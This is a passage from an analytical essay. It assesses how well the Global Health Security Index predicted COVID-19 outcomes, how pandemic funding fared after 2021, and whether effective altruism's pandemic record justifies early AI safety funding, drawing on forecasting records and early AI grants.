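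The index looks better with both corrections. In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 between index scores and excess death rates across 183 countries in 2020 and 2021, which became −0.39 after adjusting for age. After they also adjusted for national income, each extra five points on the index was associated with an age-adjusted excess death ratio 0.21 lower. They mainly used the 2021 edition of the index, whose data were gathered during the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly the same results. The 2024 paper covered the period before vaccines were widely available. A score 10% higher was associated with an age-adjusted death rate about 16% lower in the first 100 days of a country's outbreak and about 10% lower over 300 days, though the 300-day estimate was barely distinguishable from zero.

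### Why the favourable result is fragile

Both papers used excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the WHO or The Economist instead, the link with the overall score disappeared. They point out that those two models rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which poor countries undercount. That may be the reason, but IHME also has to model deaths where records are missing, partly from other characteristics of a country. If those characteristics correlate with index scores, the modelling could produce some of the correlation by itself. Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell, two of the three people who led the index, co-wrote the 2023 paper with Ledesma. They did report in their summary that the link disappeared with the other estimates.

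Even with IHME's estimates, the index doesn't always predict outcomes. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) used those estimates to study infection rates and the share of infected people who died in 177 countries up to September 2021. After they adjusted for age, income, altitude, season and other factors, neither the index nor any of its categories had a meaningful link with either outcome. Infection rates were lower, however, where more people trusted their government and, especially, each other. If that link is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people would have cut infections worldwide by about 40%. But causation is far from certain, because trust also tends to be low where inequality and corruption are high.

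A more recent study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), avoids modelled deaths by using only countries with complete monthly records. It covers 59 countries, most of them fairly rich. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But within the separate groups of advanced and emerging economies, the relationship was weaker and in most years no longer statistically significant. These groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

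The index seems to have mostly reflected how rich and well governed a country was. In the 2023 paper, the age-adjusted death ratio correlated at −0.59 with the risk environment category and −0.60 with government effectiveness, but only −0.27 with emergency planning and −0.12 with exercising response plans. Risk environment was also the only category whose link to deaths held with all three sets of death estimates. In 2019, the expert panel had given this category the lowest weight of the six.

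Critics also objected that countries earned points for not restricting trade and travel, even though early border closures helped places such as New Zealand. The objection is fair, although the criterion followed the WHO's rules and the expert consensus of 2019. But the criterion can't have affected the ranking much, because the average country scored 97.4 out of 100 on it. A larger problem is that countries earned little credit for being able to close their borders effectively, which mattered most for islands.

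### "Not about preparation"

One commenter on the EA Forum repeated the comparison with excess deaths, removed the indicators that seemed dubious, and still found that the index did not predict outcomes. The commenter concluded that "effective pandemic response is not about preparation", that decisions made during the crisis had mattered more, and that EA funders and the groups they supported might have overlooked this.

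Others replied that the index had measured plans on paper. Britain's pandemic plan was for influenza, and the country had run exercises without updating its plans afterwards. A bad plan might even be worse than none. The commenter answered that if only good plans count as preparation, the claim that preparation works becomes true by definition. This complaint is reasonable and applies to funders too, since a donor who pays for planning needs a way to tell good plans from bad ones before the emergency.

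Another reply was that countries with experience of SARS, the coronavirus outbreak of 2003, had prepared for something similar and did better. Taiwan set up a central command for epidemics after SARS, though the index doesn't cover Taiwan because it isn't a party to the WHO's health regulations. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, South Korea changed its laws so that it could approve tests quickly. These are good examples of preparation that worked, but experience of SARS didn't always go with better results. SARS killed more than 40 people in Canada, which had a mixed record in 2020, while New Zealand and Australia had hardly any SARS cases and did very well against COVID-19. The commenter suspected that experience had changed culture and politics more than it had changed plans.

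The most damaging reply was that years of mRNA research had made possible the fastest and most effective response of the pandemic, and many people in the field count such research as preparedness. The commenter accepted that vaccines had been very important, but said that preparedness efforts and EA funding had neglected them. The index can't settle this dispute, because a vaccine developed in one country can protect people in every country. Its poor record at predicting outcomes is much stronger evidence against judging readiness by a checklist of national capacities than against preparing.

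### Plans and money after 2021

In September 2021 the White House proposed a $65.3 billion pandemic preparedness plan over seven to ten years, mostly for vaccines, treatments and tests. The House of Representatives approved much less that November as part of the Build Back Better bill, which the Senate never passed. In March 2022 President Biden asked for $88.2 billion over five years, but Congress didn't provide it. People close to effective altruism also lobbied for funding through Guarding Against Pandemics, which sought $30 billion. Gabe Bankman-Fried ran the group, and his brother Sam was its main funder until Sam's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022.

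Congress did pass the PREVENT Pandemics Act that December. It created a permanent White House office for pandemic policy, close to what the Blue Ribbon Study Panel had wanted, but provided little new money. The office had almost no staff by mid-2025.

International efforts similarly fell short. In 2021, a panel set up by the G20 called for at least $15 billion a year in extra international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank launched in 2022, started with about $1.4 billion in total. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left its hardest part, the terms for sharing pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines, to a later annex. By then the United States had announced that it would leave the WHO, which it did in January 2026. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

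In *Tracking Health Security Progress and Building Resilience in Africa*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative described the change in 2026 as one from urgent action to "growing neglect". By 80,000 Hours' estimates, however, US biodefence spending grew by more than half between 2019 and 2026, faster than inflation. Much of the promised expansion never happened, but the field has more public money than it had when Open Philanthropy entered it.

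A version of the index for Africa, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Africa Health Security Index*, came out in July 2026 and names the Gates Foundation as its funder. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026) reports progress but finds biosecurity and laboratory safety still critically weak. Better scores would be the first sign that the index was doing what its makers hoped, but COVID-19 itself also gave countries a reason to improve.

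Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme now puts more weight on physical defences. It funds work on protective equipment, including reusable respirators that governments could stockpile for essential workers. It supports research on far-UVC, a germicidal light that can inactivate viruses in the air of occupied rooms and appears much safer for skin and eyes than ordinary germicidal lamps. It also pays for sequencing genetic material in sewage and other samples, which can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for.

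Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the programme, has argued for such measures mainly as protection against engineered pathogens worse than COVID-19, the danger Zabel ranked first in 2017. These measures have an advantage over a national plan because researchers can test how well a respirator filters or a lamp disinfects without waiting for a pandemic. Someone still has to buy and distribute the respirators, however, and a government that ignores its plans could also fail to distribute its stockpile.

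## How the record is used to defend early AI safety funding, 2020 to 2026

Most supporters of effective altruism who mention its pandemic record alongside AI safety do not say whether being right about pandemics is a reason to trust the movement about AI.

### What supporters have written

The movement's current introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, gives pandemics as its first example and AI alignment as its third. It describes people in the movement as sharing "a way of thinking" and warns that a search for neglected problems will often turn up unconventional ones. But it uses expert surveys, recent progress and economic models to make its case for AI, and mentions COVID-19 only in the passage on pandemics.

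The 80,000 Hours career guide mentions the two causes together but argues for each separately. The charity first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014, reasoning that major pandemics occur every few decades and that the world was doing little to prepare. It settled on AI in 2016, the year a neural network mastered Go much sooner than expected. The guide's case for AI relies on the growth of computing power and on what might happen once AI speeds up AI research.

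The blogger Scott Alexander came closer to a general argument in 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*. His list of effective altruism's achievements includes tens of millions of dollars for pandemic preparedness "years before COVID" and a good influence on the COVID-19 policies of some countries, which he does not name. He also argues that the movement's popular and unpopular conclusions "come from the same process", but his example of a popular conclusion is saving about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria. Alexander was relying on the movement's health charities much more than its pandemic grants to support its views on AI.

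*Effective altruism has very good epistemics*, a 2026 EA Forum post by a blogger who works at the research group Forethought, argues explicitly from the movement's record. It counts pandemics and AI as two matters on which the movement was right and its critics were wrong, and tells readers to think twice before mocking the movement's other odd ideas, "Because we might soon be vindicated." According to the post, William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had used many of the same examples in a recent talk. The post uses pandemics and AI together to support the movement's other beliefs, rather than using pandemics to support early AI safety funding. None of these writers argues outright that COVID-19 showed such funding to be wise.

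Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, mentions COVID-19 only once, as an example of how unprepared businesses were for sudden change. Matthews, who works for Coefficient Giving, wrote in Vox in 2015 that AI was distracting the movement from poor people and animals, and now considers that a mistake. Matthews had assumed in 2015 that if AI were so important, banks, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would already be preparing for it. The pandemic helped to show that this was a bad assumption. Matthews trusts the people who worried about AI because of their predictions about AI.

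### The argument in full

If the inference from pandemics to AI is to work, it needs something like these premises:

1. Before 2020, the funders judged that a major pandemic was a serious risk and that too little money was going to reduce it.
2. Most other people who could have acted missed the risk or did little about it.
3. COVID-19 showed that the funders' judgement was correct.
4. The funders reached that judgement by a general method, and the same method picked out AI.
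5. A method that has succeeded on a risk most people ignored deserves more trust the next time.

It would follow that funders had good reason to pay for AI safety early.

The funders did take pandemics seriously, although they mostly feared engineered ones. The argument that preparedness was neglected was stronger for independent policy work than for the field as a whole. The claim that few others took pandemics seriously is harder to defend. *Effective altruism has very good epistemics* calls effective altruists "some of the only people thinking seriously about pandemic preparedness", but the specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2014 were also doing so, as were the Gates Foundation and the other backers of CEPI.

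COVID-19 also confirmed less than the argument needs, because being right about a danger doesn't show that money can reduce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder spends $50 million when there is a 20% chance of a pandemic that would kill 20 million people, and that the work would prevent 0.1% of those deaths. The expected benefit is

0.20 × 20,000,000 × 0.001 = 4,000 lives, or $12,500 per life

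*Effective altruism in depth* says that insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500. To be as cost-effective, the pandemic work would have to prevent about 0.23% of the deaths. We learned something from COVID-19 about the first two numbers in the calculation, but very little about the third, which determines whether the grant was better than bednets.

Defenders can reply that a grant should be judged by its expected value and doesn't need a disaster to justify it, just as fire insurance isn't a waste of money in a year without a fire. This is a good defense of AI safety funding, since nobody should wait for a catastrophe before deciding whether early funding made sense. But it also makes COVID-19 less useful as a vindication, because if the pandemic grants were a good bet in 2017, they would have been just as good a bet without the pandemic.

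The premise about a common method has a different problem, which is that the funders asked the same three questions about pandemics and AI but had much better evidence for the answers on pandemics. Historians can estimate how often pandemics come by counting past ones, but nobody can do that for an AI takeover. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that expertise counts for much less when a forecast reaches more than a decade ahead and needs several assumptions to hold at once.

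Without a base rate, the risk from AI is uncertain but not necessarily small. Forecasters can also study parts of the problem that do have a history, such as how fast AI systems improve. Still, a success with pandemics gives more reason to trust the funders' views on the next pandemic than their views on AI.

A fair score for futurism would also have to include the warnings that people forget. If a group warns of ten independent disasters, and each has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The group would probably have a success to point to even if it had no special foresight. Matthews mentions the Extropians, a group of futurists whose predictions went badly wrong, and the score would have to include them too.

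*Effective altruism has very good epistemics* shows how easily a list of successes can grow. It says that effective altruists had warned about both plausible causes of COVID-19, a laboratory leak and animal farming, so the author would have claimed a success either way. Among these successes, the post also counts the Trump administration's destruction of much of USAID, the American aid agency, because effective altruists had always said that health aid mattered. One commenter objected that USAID was destroyed by the politics of aid, which critics had accused the movement of neglecting.

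### How much COVID-19 should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to put these objections together. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the funders' method is special, meaning better than ordinary expert judgement at picking out future disasters, and a 70% chance that it is about as good. Suppose also that a special method would have put pandemics on its list with 95% probability. All these numbers are invented. Then

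odds after = odds before × (chance a special method lists pandemics ÷ chance ordinary judgement lists pandemics)

The chance of the virus appearing cancels out because it was the same whichever view of the method is true. If 80% of ordinary experts would also have listed pandemics, the odds become (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.95 ÷ 0.80) = 0.51, a probability of 34%.

| Share of ordinary experts who would have listed pandemics (invented) | Strength of the evidence (0.95 ÷ share) | Belief that the method is special, starting from 30% |
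|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 34% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 50% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 80% |

Since so many specialists were worried before 2020, the first row is probably closest to the truth, and a rise from 30% to 34% gives the argument little support. If skill with biological risks has only an even chance of carrying over to AI, the rise falls from four percentage points to two.

A defender could fairly argue that Open Philanthropy should be compared with other private donors, because it was choosing where to put money, not competing with epidemiologists to spot the danger. Few other private donors chose to fund pandemic preparedness, so its record looks more unusual by that comparison, perhaps nearer the second row or the third.

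But that is evidence of a different quality, the willingness to act on what experts say. It supports early AI safety funding only to the extent that AI experts were saying something similar. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of AI scientists, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Expert support was much weaker in 2015, when Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants.

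### Did LessWrong see COVID-19 early?

Some members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, make the related claim that the forum recognised COVID-19 before almost anyone else. Its members, often called rationalists, overlap with effective altruists and were among the first to worry about AI. In *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early?* (December 2025), Yarrow Bouchard checked the dates of the forum's posts and called the story a myth.

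| Date in 2020 | On LessWrong | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 28 January | | 37% of Americans in one poll very concerned about spread in the US; 49% of Canadians in another see a threat to the world |
| 2 February | | New York Times reports that experts think a pandemic likely |
| 5 February | Second post with the COVID-19 tag | |
| 25 February | Members discuss when to cancel a workshop | CDC warns of severe disruption; San Francisco declares an emergency; US shares down about 7.5% since 14 February |
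| 26 February | | Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medicine |
| 28 February | Most prominent post urging members to prepare | |
| First week of March | Number of posts explodes | US states declare emergencies; shoppers empty stores |

By these dates the forum as a whole was, if anything, a few days behind the CDC. The audit is limited, though, because it compares forum posts with opinion polls, and nobody polled LessWrong's members. Defenders also found individual warnings from 24 to 27 January on the forecasting site Metaculus and on the EA Forum. But any large group will include a few people who worry early, and more than a third of Americans were already telling pollsters they were very concerned.

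The best reply is that rationalists acted unusually. One defender remembered insisting to sceptical friends and coworkers that daily life was about to change, weeks before they accepted it. Wei Dai, a longtime member of the community, reported a gain of 700% from betting that the virus would hit the stock market. But people who lose money on such bets seldom post about it, so we can't infer from one big win how members' bets did on average.

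Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, has credited the rationalists with persuading him that Britain had to change its policy. Bouchard doubts the story, partly because 229 scientists were still pleading for tougher measures on 14 March, more than two weeks after the blog post in question. Another commenter accepted it but thought it showed the rationalists' access more than their insight, since Cummings happened to read their blogs and probably didn't read survivalist forums. *How we failed* argues that American rationalists should have had an easier route to officials, through Open Philanthropy's funding of CHS, yet had less influence than the rationalist forum got in Britain from one reader.

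Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background who was heavily involved in effective altruism, gave a mixed verdict in an April 2020 interview that Bouchard quotes. He said that many effective altruists had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most people, especially non-experts. But he also thought that much of their discussion was overconfident and badly researched, and that the British government's scientific advisers had been weeks ahead of it. The grants show the same pattern, in that the movement looks good compared with the general public but ordinary compared with specialists.

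One commenter said the track record matters for AI because people sometimes use such records, openly or by implication, "to bolster the case for concern about AI risks". The commenter wanted similar audits of the movement's other famous predictions, including those about AI. They also pointed out that identifying a broad kind of danger is different from being right about dates and mechanisms.

### Warnings that institutions ignored

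Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, drew a gloomier lesson from the pandemic in 2020. Many people in the field hoped that AI would develop gradually, known as a slow takeoff. On one common definition, this means the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Gradual change should give institutions warning signs, time to agree that there is a problem, and a chance to learn from earlier, weaker systems.

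Krakovna argued that governments had all three advantages with COVID-19 and wasted them. Countries had lived through SARS, but its lessons didn't carry over well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the epidemic grew in China, and most did neither. As late as March, people were calling the virus "just like the flu". Krakovna concluded that nobody should expect a slow takeoff to go well by default unless institutions improved.

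One reader replied that most institutions had taken about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but might be quick enough for AI, where they could have years. The reader also thought that the causes of misalignment would stay much the same as systems grew stronger, so people could study them in advance. Another answered that the failures of 2020 hadn't involved anything new or difficult. Regulators held up tests, and governments waited weeks to lock down when simple arithmetic showed the harm of waiting. The first reader conceded that this weakened part of their argument.

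Krakovna said the pandemic had only slightly changed her already low opinion of institutions. In a later comment, she added that Britain had delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas. She thought governments had reacted faster to Omicron, which gave her some hope that they improve with practice, at least on warnings that resemble earlier ones.

This argument uses COVID-19 better than the claim of vindication does, because it relies on what governments did, which the pandemic tested directly. It supports early funding because, if governments won't act on a clear warning, somebody has to pay for the research before the warning comes. But it lowers the value of grants meant to persuade governments, and much of the pandemic money went to such grants.

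### The forecasting record on AI

Evidence about AI itself is more relevant, and there is now a lot of it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

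Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reported that AI seemed to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had thought extreme, was among the most accurate, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

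Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, against an actual 40.7%. The large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%. Todd and most forecasters expected that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on GDP or employment, and so far it hasn't.

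This record is much more direct evidence of the foresight of AI safety's early funders than COVID-19 is. In 2015, before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, they bet that AI might soon become one of the most important technologies in the world. Most AI experts didn't expect that, so the bottom row of the table is closer to the truth here than the top one. The record confirms AI's rapid progress and importance, but scores on mathematics tests can't show how likely people are to lose control of it.

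### What the early AI money achieved

Open Philanthropy's larger AI grants before 2020 add up to more than its pandemic grants from the same years.

| Date | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for a research grant competition | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $3.75 million over three years |
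| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million over five years |

These grants total about $95 million, though more than half went to a centre that studies technology and national security broadly. The OpenAI grant gave Open Philanthropy a seat on the board of the laboratory, which was then a non-profit.

In his list, Alexander credits the movement with founding the field of AI safety and developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers. OpenAI's safety team wrote the original RLHF paper, and its lead author, Paul Christiano, identified as an effective altruist. RLHF made models easier to control, but it also made them far more profitable to build. Alexander also calls it the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race in AI.

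When Matthews' essay *The AI people have been right a lot* appeared on the EA Forum, one commenter accepted that the movement had been right about AI's progress but doubted that it had changed much. The commenter argued that companies would have studied how their models work anyway, because they want reliable products, and that films such as *The Terminator* had already made people afraid of intelligent machines. Defenders cited better-staffed government safety institutes, independent groups that test models, and training programmes for researchers. They thought some of this would have happened without the movement, but later. Another commenter pointed out that these are all steps towards safety, and that the question had been whether such steps made AI any safer.

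A third commenter raised a more serious possibility, that early safety advocates had made the AI race start sooner and run faster. They had helped introduce DeepMind's founders to each other, boosted the founding of OpenAI and got future company leaders obsessed with the technology. Some went on to build frontier systems themselves. Anthropic's founders included several effective altruists, and its first investors included Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor. The commenter hadn't studied the history closely enough to take a side, but thought it plausible that AI safety work had been harmful overall as a result.

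henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, replied to Matthews in a similar spirit, using scientists who study viruses as an example of how being right can make things worse. It is an apt comparison, because research meant to protect people from a dangerous virus can also create one.

The money from AI complicates the accounts further. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which another commenter valued at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever paid out. The founders made that money by building the kind of AI that the early grants were supposed to make safe, but if much of it goes to global health and animal welfare, the early interest in AI safety may end up doing a great deal for the causes that Matthews once accused it of crowding out.
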